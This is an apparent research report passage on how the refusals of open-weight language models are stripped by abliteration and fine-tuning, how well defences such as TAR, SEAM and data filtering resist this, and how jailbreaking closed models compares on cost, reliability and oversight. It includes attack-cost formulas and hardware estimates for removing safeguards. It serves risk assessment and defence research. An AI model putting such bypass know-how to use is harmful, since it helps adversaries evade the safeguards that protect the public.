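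TAR's 26 per cent depends heavily on how the answers are judged. When Kuo and colleagues used a different judging program on a separate part of BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded on 83 per cent of requests against TAR and 98 per cent against SEAM. For HarmBench, their paper gives two figures, 33 and 77 per cent, for what it describes as the same full search against TAR. TAR probably resists abliteration better than SEAM, but by an uncertain margin. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test much more, to 47 per cent, compared with 63 for the SEAM model and 68 for the undefended one.

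Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to this attack. During training, they abliterate the model one layer at a time and find the layer where the edit most increases the likelihood of harmful answers. They then adjust the original weights so that the edited model gets worse at producing such answers.

ART helped, though not enough to make abliteration impractical. On a Gemma model with a billion weights, it cut the attack's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent, but the model began refusing 11 per cent of harmless requests. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 99 to 65 per cent and did nothing against fine-tuning. When ART was combined with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67 per cent of the time and fine-tuning 43 per cent. An adversary with the weights can try both attacks and use whichever works better.

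### Gradient sealing

A more recent method is designed to stop a model from learning forbidden material at all. Many of a language model's internal units work like gates that respond very little and pass on almost no gradient when their input is strongly negative, so training hardly changes the weights that feed them. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a disposable copy of the model on forbidden examples to see which gates open. They then push the inputs of those gates into the negative range in the original model.

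After 125 steps of an attack, the model protected by gradient sealing scored 34 per cent on the WMDP biosecurity questions, against 65 per cent for the undefended one. A model protected by an older defence, RMU, scored 35 per cent in the same test. Under longer attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues, on a different model, the score with RMU climbed back to 65 per cent. The attack on gradient sealing was therefore probably too weak to show much about how well it resists tampering.

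A separate test used facts about invented authors, which the models had not seen in training. With Qwen3.5-9B, the defence gave no protection when the attacker's facts differed from the developer's: the extraction score was 93 per cent with the defence and 91 per cent without it. When both sides used the same facts, the score fell to 45 per cent. The first result is more relevant because a developer will rarely have the adversary's exact training data.

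### Keeping knowledge out of pre-training

TAR and SEAM both start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data with most of that material removed. A program first searched every document for about 6,000 terms associated with biological threats. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then classified each document containing at least two of the terms as one to keep or remove. Filtering took less than one per cent of the computation needed for training.

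The keyword search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test set, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The strictest filter used keywords alone and removed about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. Even so, general ability hardly changed. One filtered model scored 45 per cent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 46 per cent for the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models and not merely suppressed.

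The models were small, however, and weaker than others of their size. They had not been trained as chatbots, and the tests were multiple-choice. Larger models may be able to work out some of the missing facts from related subjects that no filter removes.

Filtering works much less well for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can find and remove them. Complying with a harmful request takes no such knowledge, only the ability to follow instructions, which a developer cannot filter out without making the model useless. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another project had pre-trained on data cleared of toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

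According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. They also cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. Whether filtering would work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

An adversary can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is a fair point for a trained biologist,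 but a novice might still need the model to explain the paper.

### How many steps a defence survives

Published claims about how many fine-tuning steps defences withstand differ by a factor of hundreds, but the experiments behind them measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier methods struggled to survive more than "a few dozen" steps, and elsewhere that attacks undo them within several hundred. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and Qi and colleagues quote an earlier claim of 5,000. O'Brien and colleagues report 10,000 for their own models.

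| Defence and test | Model | Length of attack | Result on biosecurity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, tested by Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Usually 500 steps | 35% on average, against 71% undefended |
| TAR, tested by Qi and colleagues | Same model, as released | 1,000 steps of 32 or 64 examples | Over 60% in the best runs |
| Filtering, tested by O'Brien and colleagues | Purpose-built, 6.9 billion weights | About 10,000 steps of 16 examples | Still resistant at the end |
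| Gradient sealing, tested by Li, Wang and colleagues | Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 125 steps of 16 examples | 34%, against 65% undefended |

First, the steps differ in size. The filtered models went through about 160,000 examples (10,000 steps of 16), while the longest attack that broke TAR used 64,000 (1,000 steps of 64). That is ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples, although the examples may also have differed in length.

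The numbers also measure different things, since the low figures for earlier defences are the points at which an attack succeeded, while 10,000 is where O'Brien and colleagues stopped testing. Attacking a filtered model is also harder than attacking one trained with TAR, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than uncover knowledge that TAR has hidden. Removing refusals is easier than either, because the attacker doesn't need to recover or add any knowledge.

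The claims are mostly compatible, apart from the early claim that TAR could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, which failed when Qi and colleagues tested it. Filtering seems to last much longer than the alternatives, but nobody has compared it directly with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to train. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

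### What the defences would cost an adversary

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's cost. The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert time.

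TAR or SEAM might stop a hobbyist on RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 who gives up after a single standard attack, but would not stop one who tries several. TAR is particularly weak against LoRA, the cheap method a hobbyist is most likely to use. Filtering is a more serious obstacle if the hobbyist wants the model to have specialist biology knowledge, because they could afford the computing but probably not the training material or the expertise to judge it. If they only want a model that never refuses, filtering will not stop them.

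A funded criminal group at OC3, with up to $1 million and several months, could pay for the computing and the data. Filtering would delay the group and use up perhaps a tenth of its budget, which might be enough to make it choose an unfiltered model instead. If the group wants help with fraud or hacking, there is little evidence that filtering would slow it down.

None of these defences would stop a state. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, so an OC4 operation with $10 million could afford to train its own unfiltered model of that size many times over. It could not afford to build a frontier model, but it could hire the experts needed to put the missing knowledge back into an open frontier model.

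Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, but argue that developers should aim to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. This is a reasonable aim, because a defence that stops people with little money or patience is useful even if a state can break it. Qi and colleagues add that a modest defence could still prevent companies from weakening a model's safeguards by accident. It could also allow more time for other precautions against biological attack.

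How long a defence lasts depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. The forum essay considers two cases, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. If only hardware improves, costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 2.7 over three years. If training methods improve too, costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, or 74 over three years. To keep the cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years, a defence would have to cost about $27,000 to break today in the first case and about $700,000 in the second. The $200 attack on the filtered models gives only a lower bound on the cost of breaking them, but it is far below both figures. According to the essay, nobody has published measurements of how the cost grows with the size of the model. Capable AI agents may also increasingly do the engineering for adversaries who lack the skill.

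Developers of open models would also have to adopt these defences widely. An adversary who finds one model hard to alter can download another, so a filtered model adds little protection while an equally capable unfiltered one is available.

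## What weight access adds to prompting

An adversary who can get what they want by prompting a model has little reason to alter its weights. The value of weight access therefore depends on how well prompting works, which varies widely between closed systems and between topics.

### How well prompting works on closed models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government testing. The institute's staff pose as attackers and have found at least one universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. A universal jailbreak works on a range of malicious requests to a given model.

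Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

However, biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, as capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute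 attributes most of the difference to how much work the developer has put into defences.

These tests cover models released up to October 2025. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the hours of expert work that the earlier attacks required.

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to XOOMAR, a commentator on a software developers' site, this took more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken the model by prompting. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault,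 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and that Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

In its September 2026 system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top of five bands on a draft scale that Anthropic had published for cybersecurity jailbreaks, so a jailbreak rated below it could still be useful to a criminal. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. These are also Anthropic's findings about its own product.

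Jailbreaking does not seem to lower the quality of a model's answers much. The UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and that the answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This weakens what might have been a good argument for tampering with the weights, that it gives better answers than jailbreaking. The finding does not show that a novice could use the information, and it is weaker evidence about long tasks, where an AI agent may have to get past a filter at every step.

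### Filters, patches and bans

A successful jailbreak has to get past safeguards outside the weights as well as the refusals trained into them. Anthropic combines safety training with access controls, monitoring after the event, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. The company deliberately set them to block some harmless requests so that only those that look clearly safe get through.

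Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that much of a model's protection can lie outside its weights. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. A thief who copied the weights would not have to defeat the classifiers that protect Fable.

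Even an imperfect filter is a serious obstacle when the provider monitors attempts to get past it. If the filter blocks each attempt with an independent probability of 99 per cent, an adversary needs 100 attempts on average to get one answer. The provider has a record of the failures and could close the account long before the adversary succeeds. It can also patch any weakness it discovers, and the adversary then has to find another.

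Filters protect some subjects much better than others. Fraud and scams fall outside the scope of Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the activities outside that scope. A fraudster who wants persuasive emails may gain little from weight access, because a weakly defended closed model will write them, but someone seeking help with a pathogen has more to gain.

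### Six measures for comparing routes

The table below compares prompting and tampering on six measures, because a success rate alone isn't enough to tell which works better for an adversary. The last column describes an adversary who removes the refusals from a private copy of the model and runs it on their own hardware.

| Measure | What it means | Jailbreaking a closed model | Tampering with a private copy |
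|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of harmful requests that get a useful answer | High with a working universal jailbreak, otherwise low | Usually high, though a clumsy attack can ruin the model |
| Capability reached | How able the answering model is | Up to the best models on sale | Limited to models whose weights the adversary has |
| Cost per useful answer | All spending, including on failures, divided by useful answers | Mainly expert time and lost accounts | Mainly set-up, then a small running cost |
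| Visibility | Whether a provider can see the misuse | Provider receives every request | No provider involved |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can end the access | Provider can patch, ban or shut down | Nobody can reliably recall the copy |
| Harm to other users | Whether the route can turn the model against people who rely on it | No, since the weights stay as they were | Only if the adversary gets others to use the altered copy |

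Reliability has to count useful answers, not just compliant ones, which is why Hossain and colleagues discarded badly damaged models.

Adversaries will also weigh the measures differently. A spammer may care mostly about cost and open a new account whenever a provider closes the old one. An intelligence service could care more about leaving a record of its questions on a foreign company's servers than about cost. Someone planning a months-long project has to consider whether their access will last.

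The UK AI Security Institute's timings give a rough idea of the overall advantage. Experts broke open-weight models far faster than well-defended closed ones, and Davies puts the difference at about 15 times. But closed models with weaker defences took about as long to break as open-weight models, and so did getting well-defended models to answer in less protected subjects. Having the weights therefore helps most where closed developers have put the most work into defences.

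### Tampering as a test of a model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared prompting and tampering on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each a form of training meant to make the model lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the model's input and six that altered its weights or internal activity.

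The table shows scores on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where random guessing gets 25 per cent. For each method, it shows the version that was best at both removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability.

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
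| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Input attacks recovered only a little of the suppressed knowledge, while tampering often recovered nearly all of it. The original model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, and there tampering added almost nothing and the best input attack did slightly better. The better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

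TAR looks like the exception, but it had also damaged the model. Che and colleagues scored each method by subtracting the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

U = [(H − H′) − (G − G′)] / (H − 0.25)

H and G are the original model's scores for hazardous knowledge and general ability, and H′ and G′ are the scores after unlearning. A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting cut hazardous knowledge by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR cut hazardous knowledge by 0.42 but also cut general ability by 0.38, which gives 0.09. TAR's models often had trouble writing fluently, which makes their resistance less impressive.

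The tampering also required little training. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. One step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

This makes fine-tuning a useful test even for closed models, whose users cannot access the weights. A developer cannot try every prompt that outsiders will think of, but it can fine-tune its own model and see how the model then behaves. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. They tested the idea against a prompt attack that team members at the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can achieve, not a guaranteed upper limit.

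The team also attacked nine ready-made models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks. All the models in both experiments came from one 8-billion-weight Llama, so other families may behave differently. The comparison may also overstate how well prompting works, because two of the five input attacks search for a prompt using the model's gradients, which someone limited to an API cannot see. But it may understate it too, because the input attacks had to find something that worked for every question, whereas a real attacker can adapt to each reply.

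### Holding the weights without changing them

Having the weights provides some of the advantage even if no one changes them. A person who runs a model on their own machine can leave out the filters and write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider normally controls. They can prefill the start of the model's replies and try as often as they like without losing an account. They can also alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, without changing the stored weights.

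*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how well safeguards stand up to this. It used three models:

- Qwen3.5-9B
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pre-training
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, the approach that SEAM takes

One set of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other suppressed refusal in the activations. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses on safety benchmarks. The study concludes that safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning "remain brittle" under these attacks, which require fewer resources than fine-tuning. It recommends testing a model at the level of prompts, activations and weights before release.

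These are small models, and the finding does not show that every such attack works well. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, also from ICML, found that prefilling and abliteration raised success rates against defended models from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. Of the two attacks, only abliteration changes the weights. Kuo and colleagues ran the same two attacks on the same three test sets, so the two papers are not really independent evidence. In their tests on an ordinary Llama, prefilling alone added no more than seven percentage points. Suppressing refusal inside the model is probably the more powerful technique, though a well-chosen system prompt may make prefilling stronger.

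Suppressing refusal while a model runs can have much the same effect as editing it out of the weights. Editing the weights is more convenient because the altered file works in ordinary software and the adversary can share it. Changing the weights matters more when the adversary wants to corrupt a copy that others use or to train in a new skill, which OpenAI only partly managed with gpt-oss.

Someone who only wants a model that does not refuse therefore gets most of the benefit just from having the weights. A licence or law that prohibits modifying a model but lets anyone run it would allow much of this misuse, even if everyone obeyed it.

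### When tampering becomes cheaper

This example shows how an adversary might choose between the two routes on cost. The figures are invented, but the price per prompt is realistic. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token reply costs 4.8 cents.

Suppose 5 per cent of an adversary's prompts to a closed model produce a useful answer, and 2 per cent lead the provider to close the account. An account then lasts for 1 / 0.02 = 50 prompts on average and yields 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 useful answers. If a new account costs $20 and each prompt costs $0.05, the adversary spends $20 + 50 × $0.05 = $22.50 per account, or $9 per useful answer. In general, the cost is

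c = (bA + p) / s

where b is the chance that a prompt ends the account, A is the price of an account, p is the price of a prompt and s is the chance of a useful answer.

Suppose a tampered open model costs $500 to set up and $0.06 per useful answer after that. It becomes the cheaper choice once the adversary needs n answers, where

n = 500 / (9 − 0.06) ≈ 56

Someone with three questions should stick to prompting, and someone with thousands should tamper.

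The result depends heavily on how well the prompts work. If the adversary has a universal jailbreak that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with the same risk of a ban, the cost falls to $0.50 per answer and the break-even point rises to about 1,140 answers. But the adversary first has to find the jailbreak. At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $700, which is more than the open model's set-up. Ten minutes would cost about $17, and prompting would then stay cheaper for roughly the first 1,100 answers. By making jailbreaks harder to find, the developer of a closed model can protect that model but also make tampering with someone else's open model more attractive.

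All this assumes that an answer from one model is as good as an answer from the other. Now suppose that the closed model is much more capable, and that 80 per cent of its answers actually work when the adversary tries them, compared with 8 per cent of the open model's. If trying an answer costs t dollars, the costs per working answer are

closed: (9 + t) / 0.8  open: (0.06 + t) / 0.08

This leaves out the $500 set-up cost, an omission that favours only the open model. The two models cost the same when t is about $0.93. Below that, the open model is cheaper because the adversary can generate many bad answers and discard them, for example when a computer can automatically check whether code runs. Above it, the closed model is cheaper, even at $9 an answer. If each trial takes $1,000 of laboratory work, a working answer costs about $1,260 with the closed model and $12,500 with the open one.

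A task that the open model cannot do at all also has no break-even point. The choice then depends on how long the adversary is willing to wait for a better open model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put two recent open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

Legal risk and skill matter as well as money. An adversary who fears prosecution might pay far more than $500 to keep their questions off a provider's servers, and one who lacks the skill to alter a model might keep buying accounts well past the break-even point.

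### Marginal risk

Comparing weight access with prompting is one way to assess marginal risk, the harm that a form of access makes possible beyond what an adversary could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that showing an open model can explain something dangerous does not show that releasing it adds to the danger, because the same explanation may be available from a search engine or a closed model. They say an assessment should first identify a specific threat and establish the existing risk and defences, then determine what risk the open model adds and how easily society could defend against it.

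Comparing a tampered model with a jailbroken closed model prevents an evaluator from blaming weight access for every harmful answer the tampered model gives. If a closed model will write the same phishing email after a ten-minute jailbreak, tampering has added little apart from privacy and permanence. It has added much more if the jailbreak takes an expert seven hours and stops working after a patch. The difference also depends on the adversary's skill, since a novice who cannot find a jailbreak may still be able to download a model that somebody else has altered.

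The main weakness of measuring marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If a novice has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out some harmful project with today's tools, and each of the next ten open models adds two percentage points, the chance will reach 22 per cent. Yet every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk compared with the previous model, and no single release would have looked like the one to stop. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss is open to this objection because it compared the model partly with rival open models.

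Anthropic's severity scale has the same property by design. The company illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a more severe score. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

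A score of zero is reasonable for Log4Shell because defenders caught up as well. The same score would be harder to justify if the baseline had risen only because another company had released a capable open model, leaving attackers better equipped and the flaws unfixed. Kapoor and colleagues also ask about defences, so their full framework distinguishes the two situations, unlike a bare comparison with the best available alternative.

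Improvements in open models can also change what closed developers try to prevent. Anthropic aims to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It thinks allowing the rest does more good than harm, because defenders also need to find and fix flaws. Under that rule, Fable should block less as open models improve.

Evaluators could deal with this by reporting two figures, one relative to the best tools available now and one relative to those available on a fixed date. The first measures what a single release or jailbreak adds, and the second measures how far the total has risen since that date. The second matters more to a hospital or a water company deciding how much protection it needs.

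The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a capability becomes cheap and easy to misuse. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because models of any given ability keep getting cheaper to build. The buffer is largely over once people can download an equally capable model and strip its refusals. If the gap in cybersecurity stays at four to seven months, defenders will have about that long to prepare.

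## Open releases and the people who alter them

Someone who wants an altered open-weight model can download one instead of making it. A fairly small number of people remove the safeguards and publish the altered models, others repackage them to run on ordinary computers, and a much larger number only download them.

### Makers and downloaders

10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), traced this supply chain on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. The team found 3,471 original altered models from at least 1,055 accounts. Of these accounts, 61 per cent published a single model, while 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the total. A largely separate set of accounts published 8,164 copies compressed to fit on ordinary machines, an average of 2.4 for each original. Three of these accounts made 52 per cent of the copies.

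Until November 2025, removing a model's safeguards required working knowledge of its internals. Then a free program called Heretic made it possible with one typed command. People had been publishing about 89 original altered models a month, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Downloading an altered model takes even less skill. Models of 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41 per cent of the altered models and copies. At half a byte per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Ollama, a program for running models at home, downloads and starts one with a single command. Some developers put altered models behind bots on the messaging service Telegram, where the user only has to type a message.

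People who download an altered model may know little about how good their copy is. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison that one user posted on Hugging Face, the most downloaded altered version of a small Google model, with 796,331 downloads, was also the most badly damaged.

### Counts and downloads

Counts of altered models depend on the method. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to search more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face and identified 11,598 without safeguards by March 2025. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a conference talk later that year, Casper reported finding about 7,000 by searching the site for "uncensored" and "abliterated". In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 with such tags in July 2026. The total from 10a Labs is about 12,200, including compressed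 copies and models made by merging others.

These figures do not show a decline. A search by tag misses any model whose publisher described it differently, and the larger counts rely on software to classify each entry. 10a Labs used GPT-5 for this and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. 10a Labs also counted pages on one website, where several pages may hold the same model in different formats. The rise in monthly output after Heretic appeared is better evidence of growth, because it comes from one study using one method.

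Lin and colleagues found that altered models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in all. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least a seventh of the total, and a typical model had far fewer than the average. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, so these figures don't measure how many people have the models. Not everyone who downloads these models is an adversary. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for example, took the refusal-free models for their safety experiments from Hugging Face.

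### Documented misuse

The clearest case of harm from altered weights is the child sexual abuse imagery that offenders make with modified open image generators. According to Casper, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, has observed that offenders prefer open models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where there is little opportunity to moderate or detect what they produce.

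Other image abuse requires no tampering by the user. The European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

Sellers of criminal chatbots often change the underlying model less than they advertise. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, reported in 2025 on two chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT. One was xAI's closed Grok model with a system prompt written to get around its refusals, so its seller had not changed any weights. The other was Mistral's open-weight Mixtral with a malicious system prompt and possibly some fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence of models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but prompting may explain most of what Simonovich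 saw.

10a Labs found a similar division of labour on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of 1,643 applications that use or recommend altered models, the team classed 411, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware. The hacking tools it examined were conventional programs built around somebody else's altered model. Their makers added prompts, tools and an interface but did not change the weights. The study does not show how many of these programs worked or harmed anyone.

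The public evidence on state-linked groups concerns their use of AI in general. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, these groups use AI tools to assist in cyber operations. The companies see only misuse of their own services, where attackers can change only the prompts, so the lack of documented cases involving altered open models is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run models as capable as GLM-5.2 could let criminal and quasi-state hackers manage teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in. This forecast is plausible because attackers have already worked this way with closed models.

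### How far open models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved. He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September.

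The gap is probably wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, estimates it at six to seven months and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute compares this with a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

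Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to CAISI tests described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute put it five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on a longer simulated attack it did worse than a second-tier closed model released seven months earlier.

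The choice of test also affects how models compare. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 99 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Developers cannot train for a test they have never seen, so the second result is probably a better guide to how the models perform on difficult new work.

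An open model only a few months behind the best closed models can also be much less useful to an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not gain full control of the target program on any of 41 exploit-writing tasks. The strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. Open models then improved quickly. Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on the same benchmark, compared with 78 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent in the institutes' version.

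The institutes switched off the closed models' external safeguards for these comparisons, which a criminal with an ordinary account cannot do. For a task that those safeguards reliably block, the most capable model the criminal can use may be an open one that is several months behind the closed models.

### Hardware for one of the largest models

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open models against safety removal. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word but normally has to keep all of them in memory. CAISI used rented servers with Nvidia H200 and newer chips to run a version that stores each weight in one byte.

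The table estimates the least memory that each job needs and how many H200s would supply it, at 141 gigabytes (GB) per chip.

| Job | Bytes per weight | Memory | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.5 | 377 GB | 3 |
| Run it at 8 bits per weight | 1 | 753 GB | 6 |
| Fine-tune with LoRA, training 0.5% as many numbers | 1.08 | 813 GB | 6 |
| Fine-tune every weight | 16 | 12,048 GB | 86 |

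Full fine-tuning commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide training. LoRA needs all this only for the small matrices it adds. If those matrices hold 0.5 per cent as many numbers as the model, they add 0.005 × 16 = 0.08 bytes per original weight.

These are minimum figures, because the text being processed also takes up memory. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for the first three jobs with some to spare. Full fine-tuning would take at least eleven such servers. Abliteration needs roughly the same hardware as running the model, so an adversary who wants only to remove refusals can do it with one server.

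Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights according to TechInformed. At one byte per weight, it would need at least 20 H200s, or three servers.

### Rented computing

Eight-chip servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, a server costs $32 an hour, or $320 for ten hours. That is in line with the evaluation of Kimi K2.5, in which an expert removed nearly all refusals with under $500 of computing. Someone with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could rent a server for about 31 hours. They would still have to set up the software across eight chips, which is much harder than running a small model on a laptop.

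Some companies run altered models for their customers, who then need no hardware of their own and no knowledge of machine learning. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai commissioned a version of a 24-billion-weight Mistral model with its refusals removed, and that it sells access to uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens. Unlike people who run a model themselves, these customers depend on a provider that can close their accounts.

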